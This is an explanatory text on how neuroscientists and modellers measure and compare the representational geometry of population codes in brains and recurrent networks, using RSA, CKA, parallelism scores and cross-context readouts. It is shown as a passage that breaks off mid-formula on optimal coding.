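# Shared representational geometry in brains and recurrent networks: how population codes generalise magnitudes and concepts

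## Population codes, recurrent networks and the problem of generalisation

Generalisation means applying something learned in one situation to another in which it was not taught. A person who knows what "fast" means for a sprinter can apply the word to a marathon runner. A sprinter may cover 100 metres in ten seconds, while a runner who finishes a marathon in two hours averages about 17 seconds per 100 metres, which would be slow in a sprint. "Fast" therefore means faster than usual for that kind of race, not one fixed speed, and anyone who judges both races needs some internal record of speed that represents "faster than usual" in the same way for both.

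Neuroscientists often study generalisation geometrically. They treat the joint activity of many neurons at one moment as a point in a space, compare the positions of points for different stimuli, and ask which arrangements would let a judgement learned in one context work in another. They can do the same with an artificial neural network trained on the same task, in which they can inspect every unit. In one comparison, people and a network judged numbers from different ranges, and both developed parallel "number lines", one for each range. How much a match like this explains depends on what the points represent and whether anything in the brain uses their arrangement.

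### Neural activity as a point in a space

A neuron communicates by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second. For decades physiologists studied neurons one at a time, plotting each cell's rate against a stimulus or a movement. This approach still works well in many sensory areas, but less well in the areas behind memory and decisions, where many neurons respond to mixtures of task variables and the mixture can change within a single trial (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026, *The geometry of cognition*). This is why researchers are interested in the population code, the way a group of neurons jointly represents something through its pattern of activity. The pattern can be orderly even when the individual cells look erratic.

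Suppose two neurons respond to a runner's speed. The first fires at 2, 5 and 8 spikes per second for a slow, a medium-paced and a fast runner, and the second fires at 8, 5 and 2. If we plot the first neuron's rate on one axis of a graph and the second's on the other, the three runners become the points (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2). This graph is a state space, which has one axis per neuron and in which each momentary pattern of activity is a point. The arrangement of the points is the representational geometry. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, but distances and angles are calculated in the same way.

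The three points lie on a straight line. As speed rises, activity moves in the direction (1, −1), up for the first neuron and down for the second. This direction is the coding axis for speed. In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) use the term "coding dimension" and explain that researchers find one by fitting a model that predicts the variable from the recorded activity, then projecting each state onto the fitted direction. Cells that show no tuning on their own can still contribute to this dimension. Real codes are often curved, in which case a straight axis is an approximation.

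Something also has to turn the state into a decision. The simplest candidate is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If r is the list of rates and w the list of weights, the decision is "more" when w·r exceeds the threshold. With w = (1, −1), the three runners give totals of −6, 0 and 6, so a threshold of 3 picks out the fast one. Researchers often use only linear readouts because they usually assume that a single downstream neuron or layer could read anything a linear model can decode, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

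A readout of this kind responds only to changes in activity along w. If both neurons fire faster by the same amount, as from (5, 5) to (9, 9), the total stays at 0. Motor areas of the brain seem to use this property. Activity that prepares a movement can run along different directions from the activity that produces it, so an animal can plan a reach without starting it.

Population activity usually varies along only a few directions, because neurons do not vary independently. In Ebitz and Hayden's three-neuron example, two directions account for 93% of the variation. A subspace is a flat, low-dimensional part of state space that contains most of the activity related to a task or variable. Where the region that activity occupies has a reproducible shape, possibly a curved one, researchers call it a neural manifold. The same cells can contribute to two separate subspaces. In the two-neuron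 toy example, both neurons contribute to movement along (1, −1) and along (1, 1), and Bayones and colleagues stress that the same holds for the mixed responses of real cortex.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units feed back on themselves, so that its state carries information through time. At each time step it applies one rule:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b), with output V h(t).

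Here h(t) is the list of the hidden units' activities at time t, and x(t) is the input. The tables of numbers W and U hold the strengths of the connections among the hidden units and from the input to the hidden units, and b gives each unit a constant positive or negative offset. The function f is a simple nonlinear one, such as replacing negative values with zero. The term W h(t) makes the network recurrent because the next state depends on the present one, so a number shown some steps ago can still affect the answer now. The network's dynamics are the rule by which a state and its inputs produce the next state.

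The geometry above also applies here, because the list h(t) is a point in a state space with one axis per unit, and each row of V is a set of readout weights, like w.

Training starts with random values for these weights and adjusts them using trials for which the modeller supplies the correct answers. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) uses the example of a classic experiment in which an animal watches randomly moving dots and reports their overall direction. In the network's version of the task, the input is a stream of noisy numbers, and the network should output +1 at the end if their average is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss, L, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. For every weight, training calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers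 it. In symbols, Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is any weight and η sets the size of the step. Because an early state can cause a late error, the calculation treats the network as a chain of copies, one per time step, and works backwards along the chain from the error.

The modeller chooses the task, the architecture and the training method, but does not specify the geometry. If parallel number lines appear in a trained network, they result from training, and we can ask which features of the task produced them.

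Recurrent networks only partly resemble brains. Both spread information over many simple elements that sum weighted inputs, and both have loops. But the units of a standard network pass on continuous values, whereas neurons fire spikes. One unit may also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which real neurons mostly do not do (Dale's law). The units also lack dendrites, the branches on which a neuron collects its inputs. The training method is even less like biology. Computing the exact change for one connection requires precise information about the connections downstream, and Yang and Wang report that researchers consider this unrealistic for a brain. A trained network is therefore more plausible as a hypothesis about a finished circuit than about how an animal acquired it.

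Some theorists think the missing details matter little. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) distinguish biological details that constrain which algorithm a brain can use from those that only serve whatever algorithm it has. They put spikes, dendrites and glia (the brain's supporting cells) mostly in the second group. Their constraints include the facts that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. Their best evidence is a handful of convergences between trained networks and brains. For example, recurrent networks trained to track position by adding up their own movements develop the kind of circuit that physiologists have found in the fly brain. They concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated" and that it fares best for functions such as navigation, where researchers already have a good idea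 of the algorithm.

### Sharing a code or keeping codes apart

If the two neurons in the earlier example also had to encode the speed of marathon runners, the brain could reuse the same coding axis, with fast runners near (8, 2) and slow ones near (2, 8). The old readout would then work at once, without further learning. But because both contexts would share the axis and the readout, a later adjustment to what counts as fast in a marathon would also change how sprinters are classified. A separate axis for marathons would avoid this, but the old readout would be useless for them and the brain would have to learn a new one.

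Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, measured this trade-off in about 300 people and in one simulated network per person. The learners placed six plants on a circular dial, first in their summer position and then in their winter position. A hidden rule linked the two positions. For example, winter might always be 120° clockwise from summer. The learners then did the same task with six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for another, and shifted by 180° for a third. Finally, all the learners returned to the first plants, with no feedback on the winter positions.

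People and networks both found the new plants easier when the rule was the same as the old one or close to it. After the 30° shift, however, the networks and many of the people applied the new rule to the old plants, and the networks had overwritten the old rule completely. After the 180° shift, the networks and most people kept the old rule intact, but they had learned the second task more or less from scratch. In the networks, this happened because the subspaces for the two sets of plants coincided (an angle of 0° between them) when the rules were the same or 30° apart, and were at right angles when the rules were 180° apart.

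The 30° group is the most informative because its members faced the same task but responded in two different ways. Just under half applied the new rule to the old plants. These people had also been more accurate than the rest on a plant whose winter position they had never been shown (average accuracy 0.81 against 0.69), but worse at remembering the individual summer positions (0.60 against 0.67). The cost and benefit of sharing therefore tended to occur in the same people. However, Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, and their networks were simple feedforward ones without recurrence. Their claim that overlapping subspaces cause the interference is well supported for the networks but is an inference for people.

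Recordings show that brains can keep the codes for different tasks separate. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found orthogonal, low-dimensional codes for potentially conflicting tasks in trained networks, human brain scans and monkey neurons. Partial similarity between tasks seems to be more of a problem. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, people and a network both showed interference when two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions, whereas the network treated tasks with the same dimensions and structure as a single task.

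A population can combine sharing and separation by coding speed along the same axis in both contexts and marking the context along another axis. This keeps the two sets of points apart without disturbing the readout for speed. Much of the interest in parallel codes comes from this possibility.

### What the recordings measure

A modeller can read every unit in a network exactly. Brain recordings are much less complete or exact, and the common methods are limited in different ways.

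Single-neuron recording comes closest. Fine electrodes pick up voltage changes, software detects candidate spikes, and a sorting step assigns each spike to a cell by the shape of its waveform. Current equipment can follow hundreds or thousands of cells at once, but a brain area can contain hundreds of millions. Because the method requires surgery, most of the data come from animals or from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons.

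Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and can cover the whole brain. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds, and measures them in voxels, blocks of tissue typically a few millimetres across that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp from one millisecond to the next, but each electrode mixes signals from large stretches of cortex. Ebitz and Hayden call both methods "gross pooling".

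Pooling can hide a code. The two toy neurons fire at (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), and each pair adds up to 10. A sensor that picked up only their sum would give the same reading for every runner, although the neurons distinguish the runners perfectly. So failing to find a code with EEG or fMRI is weak evidence that none exists. Pooling can also distort a code that the sensor does detect. The simplest models of neural dynamics, such as the one in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, use separate equations for how the state x changes and for what the instrument records, y(t) = C x(t) + d. Linear mixing like this keeps parallel lines parallel, unless it collapses them to points, but it can alter angles and relative distances. Two codes at right angles on the scalp may therefore not be at right angles in the cortex, and lines that look parallel on the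 scalp may diverge in the cortex along directions that the electrodes miss.

### Three questions to keep apart

A brain and a network recorded during the same task may yield arrangements of points that look alike, but the network's comes from exact unit activities and the brain's from a pooled signal. To test whether the two geometries are similar, researchers usually compare the distances among the stimuli within each system, so they don't have to match neurons to units. However, closer alignment does not always make two systems behave more alike, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. They also cite work in which the better object-recognition models often agreed less well with human judgements.

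Whether a geometry would permit generalisation is a separate question, which researchers can study in a single system. They fit a linear readout to the activity in one context and test it in another. If it works, the information is in a format that a linear readout could use in both contexts. But the researchers supplied that readout, and the brain may not contain one like it.

The hardest thing to establish is that a system generalises because of its geometry. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity from the area that represents ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Researchers could then decode ripeness from both areas. Ebitz and Hayden make a similar point about reward value, which researchers can decode from many brain regions but which may, in some of them, be a by-product of the computations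 that lead to a choice. Pohl and colleagues write that "Use implies causality", and the strongest evidence for use comes from interventions. In one experiment they describe, electrical stimulation of neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion biased reports of perceived motion towards that direction.

The corresponding experiment for the runners would shift activity along the coding axis for speed while keeping the runner on the screen the same, then check whether judgements moved towards "fast" for both sprints and marathons. In an artificial network, this takes a few lines of code. EEG only records activity, so a study that uses EEG alone cannot run this test in humans.

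## How neural geometry is measured and compared

Neuroscientists can find the direction of a coding axis without intervening, although they must intervene to move activity along it. They have many measures for this, which can give different results on the same data because each ignores different features of how the activity is arranged. A small invented example shows most of these differences.

Suppose someone judges numbers in two contexts. The low context contains 26, 28, 32 and 34, with its centre at 30, and the high context contains 31, 33, 37 and 39, with its centre at 35. The task is to say whether each number is more than the centre of its own context, so 32 counts as "more" in the low context while 33 counts as "less" in the high one. The state space has three axes, x, y and z. The low numbers lie along the x axis at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and a readout trained on them answers "more" whenever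 x is above 0. The high numbers all have y = 6, which marks their context and does not affect the readout. Their other coordinates could follow any of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Positions of 31, 33, 37 and 39 | Accuracy of the low-context readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recentred | x = −4, −2, 2, 4 | 100% |
| Absolute scale | x = 1, 3, 7, 9 | 50% |
| Orthogonal | z = −4, −2, 2, 4 (x = 0) | 50% (chance) |
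| Reversed | x = 4, 2, −2, −4 | 0% |

In the absolute-scale arrangement, a number's position depends only on its size, so 31 lies one unit above where 30 would be. All four high numbers then fall on the "more" side of the threshold, and the readout classifies only 37 and 39 correctly. In the orthogonal arrangement, the high numbers all sit exactly on the threshold, so each answer depends on noise. Both arrangements give 50% accuracy, but moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would correct every error in the absolute-scale case, whereas the orthogonal case needs new weights. The reversed arrangement gives the lowest score even though its information is intact, since swapping the two answers would make every response correct.

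All the measures start from a grid of activity with one row per condition and one column per neuron. Some need matching rows, meaning the same stimuli in both data sets. These generally suit comparisons between a brain and a network that do the same task, since the two share stimuli but not neurons. Other measures need matching columns, meaning the same neurons, and generally suit comparisons between two contexts recorded in one brain. The rows may not correspond across contexts. For example, the number 33 in one context could be the counterpart of 28 in the other, which has the same rank, or of 32 or 34, which are closest in size.

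### Tables of distances

A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of conditions. The eight numbers form 28 pairs: 6 within the low context, 6 within the high context and 16 between the two. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such tables by correlating their entries, usually by rank:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y), where each entry D_ij is the distance between the patterns for conditions i and j.

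The result does not depend on the arrangement's overall position, rotation or size in state space. A rank correlation also discards the exact distances and keeps only their order.

In all four arrangements, the six distances within the high context are 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 8, the same as in the low context. The correlation between the low-context and high-context distance tables is therefore 1 in every arrangement, even the reversed one. Only distances between contexts can distinguish the four arrangements. For example, the distances from 26 to 31 and from 26 to 39 are 6 and 10 in the recentred arrangement, 7.8 and 14.3 on the absolute scale, 8.2 and 8.2 in the orthogonal arrangement, and 10 and 6 in the reversed one.

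These are straight-line (Euclidean) distances. Many studies instead use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across neurons or electrodes. The correlation distance between any two of the patterns (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) is 0. Using this measure helps avoid results that only reflect a stronger overall signal, but it would miss the code if the brain represented larger numbers by a uniformly stronger response.

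Noise makes distances look too large. Suppose each of 50 neurons has a noise variance of 4 on a single trial, and each condition's pattern is an average over 20 trials. Noise then adds 2 × 50 × 4 / 20 = 20 to the average squared distance between any two conditions. The true squared distance between 26 and 28 is 4, so it would come out at about 24. Conditions with fewer trials would also seem further apart than the rest. Cross-validation removes this bias by splitting the trials into independent halves and multiplying the difference found in one half by the difference found in the other:

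d² = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂).

Here a and b are the average patterns for two conditions, and the subscripts mark the halves. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it averages out. The estimate can be negative when the true distance is close to zero.

Noise also tends to be shared among neighbouring electrodes. Whitening corrects for this by multiplying each pattern by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the matrix of noise variances and covariances. This shrinks directions with a lot of noise and expands those with little, so distances are in units of noise. As with the mixing of signals at the scalp, parallel lines stay parallel but right angles may change. If the noise along one axis is twice as large as along another, whitening turns coding axes at right angles along (1, 1) and (1, −1) into axes about 127° apart. An angle reported after whitening is therefore relative to the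 noise, and would differ from the angle available to a readout of the raw signals.

Luyckx (2020), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, used most of these steps in an early version of the EEG study of number lines. Participants compared two-digit numbers in three contexts, which ranged from 25 to 35, 30 to 40 and 25 to 40. This gave 11, 11 and 16 numbers, or 38 conditions. At each moment after a number appeared, Luyckx whitened the signals from 61 electrodes and built a 38 × 38 table of correlation distances. Each number in the widest range had fewer trials, because every context had the same total. Luyckx therefore also drew random subsets with equal trials per condition and averaged 100 tables built this way.

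The next step was a regression of the neural table on three model tables, each of which contained the distances that one hypothesis predicts:

D_neural = β₀ + β₁ D_context + β₂ D_magnitude + β₃ D_visual + error.

The context table had 0 for two numbers from the same context and 1 otherwise. The visual table contained differences between the images of the digits. For the magnitude table, Luyckx placed each range on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 25 in the lowest range and 30 in the highest had a distance of zero. The regression estimates how much each hypothesis explains beyond the others. Each condition occurs in 37 entries of a distance table, so the entries are not independent. Luyckx therefore fitted the regression for each participant and tested the coefficients across participants.

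A positive β₂ does not by itself establish rescaling, because a purely absolute code would also produce one. Within a context, relative and absolute scales predict the same pattern of distances, differing only in overall size. Separating them requires comparing the two models directly, as Luyckx did.

### Maps made from distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) converts a table of distances back into a map. It looks for positions z in two or three dimensions that keep the mismatch small:

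Σ (D_ij − |z_i − z_j|)², summed over all pairs.

Cognitive scientists developed the method to map people's similarity judgements, as Muttenthaler and colleagues recount, and it is now used to make many of the figures in papers on neural geometry. The directions of the map's axes are arbitrary. More seriously, the map omits whatever does not fit into its few dimensions.

A two-dimensional MDS map can show the low and high number lines as parallel even when their codes are orthogonal. The orthogonal arrangement needs three dimensions: y for the context, x for the low numbers and z for the high ones. With Euclidean distances, standard MDS keeps the directions in which the points spread most. The spread is largest along y and equal along x and z, so a two-dimensional map keeps y and may take any direction in the plane of x and z as its other axis. The number lines look perfectly parallel if that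 axis is the diagonal between x and z, and reversed if it is the other diagonal, and a tiny amount of noise could decide which picture appears.

Luyckx dealt with this by fitting a model to the distances themselves. The model placed three straight number lines of equal length in three dimensions, with two angles for each line and one parameter for the separation between them. After fitting these seven parameters to each participant's distances, Luyckx calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of lines, which is 1 for parallel lines, 0 for lines at right angles and −1 for lines pointing in opposite directions. A further model addressed scale. In its absolute version the widest range was 16/11 the size of the other two, and in its relative version all three were the same size. The fit assumes that the code forms straight lines, and the cosines are only as reliable as that assumption.

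### Comparing a brain with a network

A recording electrode has no counterpart among the units of a recurrent network, and retraining the network from different starting weights would change which unit does what. Researchers therefore usually compare brains and networks by the distances between items within each. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe representational similarity analysis (RSA) as a bridge between incompatible spaces, because it replaces each item's coordinates with its distances from the other items.

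Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also needs only matching rows. If X and Y are the two grids of activity after subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of conditions with similar patterns in one system also have similar patterns in the other. Like RSA, it is unaffected by rotation and overall scale. Directions in which activity varies a lot affect the score more than directions in which it varies little, even when the task depends on the latter.

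Suppose now that a brain has the recentred arrangement. Compared with networks that have each of the four, it would give these scores:

| Network's arrangement | RSA, all 28 distances | Linear CKA | RSA, 16 between-context distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recentred | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute scale | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Orthogonal | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Reversed | 0.44 | 0.45 | −0.79 |

With noiseless data, a brain whose readout transfers perfectly and a network whose readout transfers at chance have a CKA of 0.85. Even the reversed network gets a positive score, because 12 of the 28 distances are the same in every arrangement and all four arrangements place the contexts 6 units apart along the y axis. A high overall match shows that two systems share much of their geometry, but the shared part may be irrelevant to generalisation. Restricting RSA to distances between contexts reveals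 the difference, as does adding the right model tables to a regression.

Procrustes analysis takes a more literal approach to comparing shapes. It shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and reports the squared error that remains:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖², over all scalings s, rotations or reflections R, and shifts t.

Some versions leave out the rescaling. With or without it, if the low and high numbers in the example are paired by rank, M² is 0 in all four arrangements, because a shift and a rotation can always lay one line exactly on the other. The measure can show that two codes have the same shape, but it removes the differences in position and direction that determine whether an old readout works.

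Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows still more freedom. It searches for a weighted sum of activity in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across conditions:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds further pairs of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Reversible linear transformations of either system, such as stretching or skewing, don't change the result, and a direction with almost no activity counts as much as a dominant one. A common variant, SVCCA, therefore discards the low-variance directions first. CCA is also uninformative when there are too few conditions. With four numbers and at least three neurons in each system that vary independently, every canonical correlation equals 1, whatever the neurons respond to.

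Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied several of these measures to language models that processed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. The Procrustes error between tasks averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers' identities. In the model they examined most closely, canonical correlations between tasks were mostly 0.80 to 0.90, yet the main directions of activity in one task usually captured less than a fifth of the variance in another. High correlation and low overlap can occur together, as in the orthogonal arrangement of the example, where the canonical correlation between the contexts is 1 and the overlap is 0. A linear map could translate one code into the other, but a readout trained on one code does not include that map.

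### Comparing contexts in the same neurons

When the columns match, researchers can ask whether two contexts use the same directions in state space. They find the top k principal components for context A, which are the k directions at right angles to each other that capture the most variance, and calculate how much of context B's variance lies along them. Hu and colleagues divided this by B's total variance. The difficulty is that B's activity may be spread over many directions, in which case even B's own top components would capture only part of it. The alignment index corrects for this:

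AI = (variance of B captured by A's top k components) / (variance of B captured by B's own top k components).

The index ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for subspaces that coincide. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) used it with k = 10 in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. Participants steered an avatar on a screen to chase moving prey. The top components for the avatar's position captured 12.4% of the variance related to the prey's position, which gave an index of 0.15 after the correction.

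With one component per context, the index in the number example is 0 for the orthogonal arrangement and 1 for the recentred, absolute-scale and reversed arrangements, because shifting the code along its axis or reversing it does not change the index. The index can also depend on which context's components are used. If A varies along two directions and B along only one of them, A's two components capture all of B's variation, but B's cannot capture all of A's.

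Unlike RSA, this approach works without knowing which condition in one context corresponds to which in the other. Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, give the example of two rooms of different sizes, whose locations have no obvious one-to-one match. Their measure, subspace generalisation, projects the activity from task 2 onto all the components from task 1, so there is no need to choose k. It then adds up the captured variance from the first component to the last and takes the area under the resulting curve. A large area means the patterns that dominate one task also dominate the other.

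The researchers tested the measure on recordings from mice in two environments. When an animal changes environment, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, keep their relations to one another, whereas place cells, which tend to fire in particular locations, largely rearrange theirs. The measure detected this difference, even after they averaged cells into small groups to imitate the coarse signals of fMRI. Because a real voxel pools far more cells, they also used simulations with more than 10,000 grid cells per group.

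### Parallelism and transfer

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced a measure that does depend on the direction of a code. For each context in the number example, take the average pattern for the "more" numbers, subtract the average for the "less" numbers, and divide the result by its length. This gives a coding vector v of length 1, and the parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

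PS = v_low · v_high = cos θ.

The score is 1 for the recentred arrangement, 1 for the absolute scale, 0 for the orthogonal arrangement and −1 for the reversed one.

Bernardi and colleagues tested monkeys in eight conditions, which each variable of interest divided into two groups of four. There are 24 ways to pair the members of one group with those of the other, and each pairing gives four coding vectors with six angles between them. The researchers averaged the cosines of these angles and kept the highest average from any pairing, because they did not want to assume in advance which conditions belonged together. Taking the maximum of 24 averages biases the score upwards, so a score of, say, 0.2 has to be compared with the scores that the same search produces by chance on shuffled data.

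The absolute-scale arrangement has a perfect parallelism score, but its readout misclassifies half of the high numbers. Bernardi and colleagues warn of this possibility. In their terms, the average positions for "less" and "more" in the two contexts form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. The direction that separates the contexts runs from (0, 0) to (5, 6), about 50° from the magnitude axis instead of 90°, so changing context also moves activity along the readout axis. They add that parallel codes can also fail if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, so that noise swamps the difference, or if an elongated cloud of noise tilts the trained readout away from the coding vector.

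Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a readout trained on some conditions works on others. Bernardi and colleagues divided the conditions into two groups of four, trained a linear readout on three conditions from each group, and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over every choice of training conditions. Ordinary decoding also holds back some trials for testing, but it trains on every condition. In one frontal area, ordinary decoding identified which set of rules was in force with an accuracy of about 0.9, but accuracy on held-out conditions was at chance. The area therefore encoded the rule set in a format that varied between conditions.

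The conditions researchers hold out determine what the result means. If a readout in the number example were trained on 26, 34, 31 and 39 and tested on the other four numbers, it could do well even with orthogonal codes by using x and z together. Its success would show generalisation to new numbers in familiar contexts. Testing transfer to a new context requires training the readout entirely in one context.

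Accuracy below chance is also informative. When Chericoni and colleagues trained a readout to distinguish left from right using the avatar's position, it scored 0.73 for the prey the person was chasing but 0.32 for a second prey the person was ignoring. They attribute the below-chance score to a reversed axis. Such scores need careful interpretation because, if two objects tend to be on opposite sides of the screen, activity that tracks only one of them will look like a reversed code for the other.

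Transfer accuracy reflects everything that affects a particular readout, including its threshold, but it does not show why a readout fails to transfer. The absolute-scale and orthogonal arrangements both gave 50% accuracy, and only the parallelism score or the pattern of errors distinguishes them. Transfer accuracy and the parallelism score are therefore most useful together. Neither describes how one state changes into the next, which requires measures of dynamics.

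### Shuffled baselines and noise ceilings

Unrelated data often give a nonzero similarity score, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing its chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA and related measures rises with the number of units and falls with the number of conditions. For two populations of 100 units with random, unrelated activity, linear CKA averages about 0.93 with eight conditions and about 0.72 with 38.

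To correct for chance similarity, they keep one system's grid fixed, shuffle the rows of the other so that the row for 26 in the brain might be paired with the row for 37 in the network, and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores expected by chance. They set any score below a high percentile of this range to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1.

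Searching for the best match also inflates scores. A network has many layers and an EEG recording has many time points, and the highest of a hundred chance scores will be well above their average. The baseline must therefore include the same search. The 2026 paper *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses the method of Gröger and colleagues. It applies each shuffle to all of a model's layers and then takes the highest score, as it does with the real data.

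These corrections can change conclusions. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world more similarly as they grow. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration, this trend largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry such as CKA, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

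Shuffling cannot produce very small p-values when an experiment has few conditions. Four numbers can be ordered in only 24 ways. In the example, the true order and its mirror image produce the same table of distances, so even a perfect match cannot reach a p-value below 2/24, or about 0.08. Shuffling also tests only against the complete absence of a relationship, which is easy to rule out. Two systems can beat that baseline even when one has parallel codes and the other orthogonal ones. For transfer, Bernardi and colleagues used a more demanding baseline that places the conditions at random positions in state space. A readout can still tell such conditions apart, but nothing in their arrangement would make it generalise.

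The alignment index needs its own baseline because neural activity usually occupies few directions, so two random subspaces drawn from it overlap more than two drawn from the full state space. Chericoni and colleagues drew 1,000 random subspaces that followed the combined spread of activity in both conditions. Their observed indices were below this baseline but above zero, and they call subspaces with this intermediate overlap "semi-orthogonal".

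A noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score the data allow, since even a perfect model of the brain cannot correlate at 1 with a noisy recording. One way to estimate it is to split the recording into halves and compare them. Chericoni and colleagues compared each neuron's map of the avatar's position with its map of the chased prey's position and found an average similarity of 0.13, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two maps of the same thing, made from separate halves of the data, reached only 0.22, so 0.13 is not negligible. A ceiling from half the trials is somewhat too low for a comparison that uses all of them. In studies with many participants, researchers often estimate how well any single model could fit the whole group by correlating one person's distance table with the average of everyone else's. The activity of a network without internal noise can be read exactly,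 so in a comparison with EEG the ceiling depends almost entirely on the brain data.

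## Which geometries let a readout generalise, and what training produces them

In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) derived a formula that predicts how many examples a downstream neuron would need to learn a new task. A parallelism score describes the arrangement of activity but does not predict this number. The formula covers families of tasks that share latent variables, the underlying quantities in which the stimuli differ. For pictures of simple shapes, the latent variables might be shape, size and position, and the tasks might include telling hearts from circles and small shapes from large ones.

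### The error of a simple readout

In the model, each stimulus has a list of latent values, z, and evokes a pattern of neural activity, x. A task is a direction T in the space of latent variables, and the correct answer y is +1 if T·z is positive and −1 if it is negative. The readout receives p labelled examples and averages their activity patterns after multiplying each by its label:

w = (1/p) Σ y x.

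This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. If the two answers are equally common, w points from the average pattern for −1 to the average pattern for +1. The readout then classifies new stimuli by the sign of w·x. Its average error rate over random tasks is

E = (1/π) arctan √( π / (2p c² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 ).

Everything in the formula except p is computed from three covariance matrices: Ψ among the neurons, Ω among the latent variables, and Φ between neurons and latent variables. In the definitions below, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and N = Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ is the "noise", the neural variation that the latent variables don't explain.

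| Statistic | Definition | High when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural–latent correlation, c | Tr(ΦΦᵀ) / (Tr(Ψ) Tr(Ω)) | neurons respond strongly to the latent variables |
| Neural dimension, PR | Tr(Ψ)² / Tr(Ψ²) | activity spreads evenly over many directions |
| Signal–signal factorisation, f | Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr(Ω) Tr(ΦᵀΦ Ω⁻¹ ΦᵀΦ)) | independent latent variables have separate axes with equal variance |
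| Signal–noise factorisation, s | Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr(Ω) Tr(ΦᵀNΦ)) | noise stays off the axes of the latent variables |

Correlation and dimension appear only in the term with p, so they matter most when examples are scarce. A strong signal helps. High dimension also helps, because noise spread over many directions rarely points the same way in two examples. As p grows, this term vanishes, leaving an error that is set by the two factorisation statistics and that more examples cannot reduce.

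Suppose a noiseless code gives each of ten independent latent variables its own axis, all with equal variance. Then c is 0.1, PR is 10, f is 1 and 1/s is 0. The formula predicts an error of 29% after 10 examples, 12% after 100 and 4% after 1,000. If five of the variables instead had nine times the variance of the other five, f would fall to 0.61 and the error would never drop below about 21%. The high-variance variables would dominate the readout's weights even in tasks that depended mostly on the low-variance ones.

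That floor is partly due to the learning rule. Given enough data, a readout that fitted its weights by regression could undo the unequal stretching. Wakhloo and colleagues compared the Hebbian readout with a support vector classifier, a more powerful linear method, and found that the two methods' errors correlated strongly in every data set they analysed.

A more important restriction is that the test stimuli come from the same distribution as the examples. The formula therefore measures how easily a readout learns a new task rather than whether an old readout works in a new context. Orthogonal codes like those in the number example can do well on this measure even though an old readout fails on them. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test stimuli with different statistics to later work.

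### How the best code changes with experience

The formula can also be run in reverse, to find the code with the lowest error for a given number of examples. When the latent variables vary independently, the best code puts them on axes at right angles to each other. The variance along each axis depends on the amount of training. In the model, a latent variable that varies a lot from stimulus to stimulus has more influence on the correct answers, on average, than one that barely varies. If variable i has variance ω_i, the best code gives its axis the variance

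ψ_i = C ω_i / (2p ω_i + π Σ_k ω_k),

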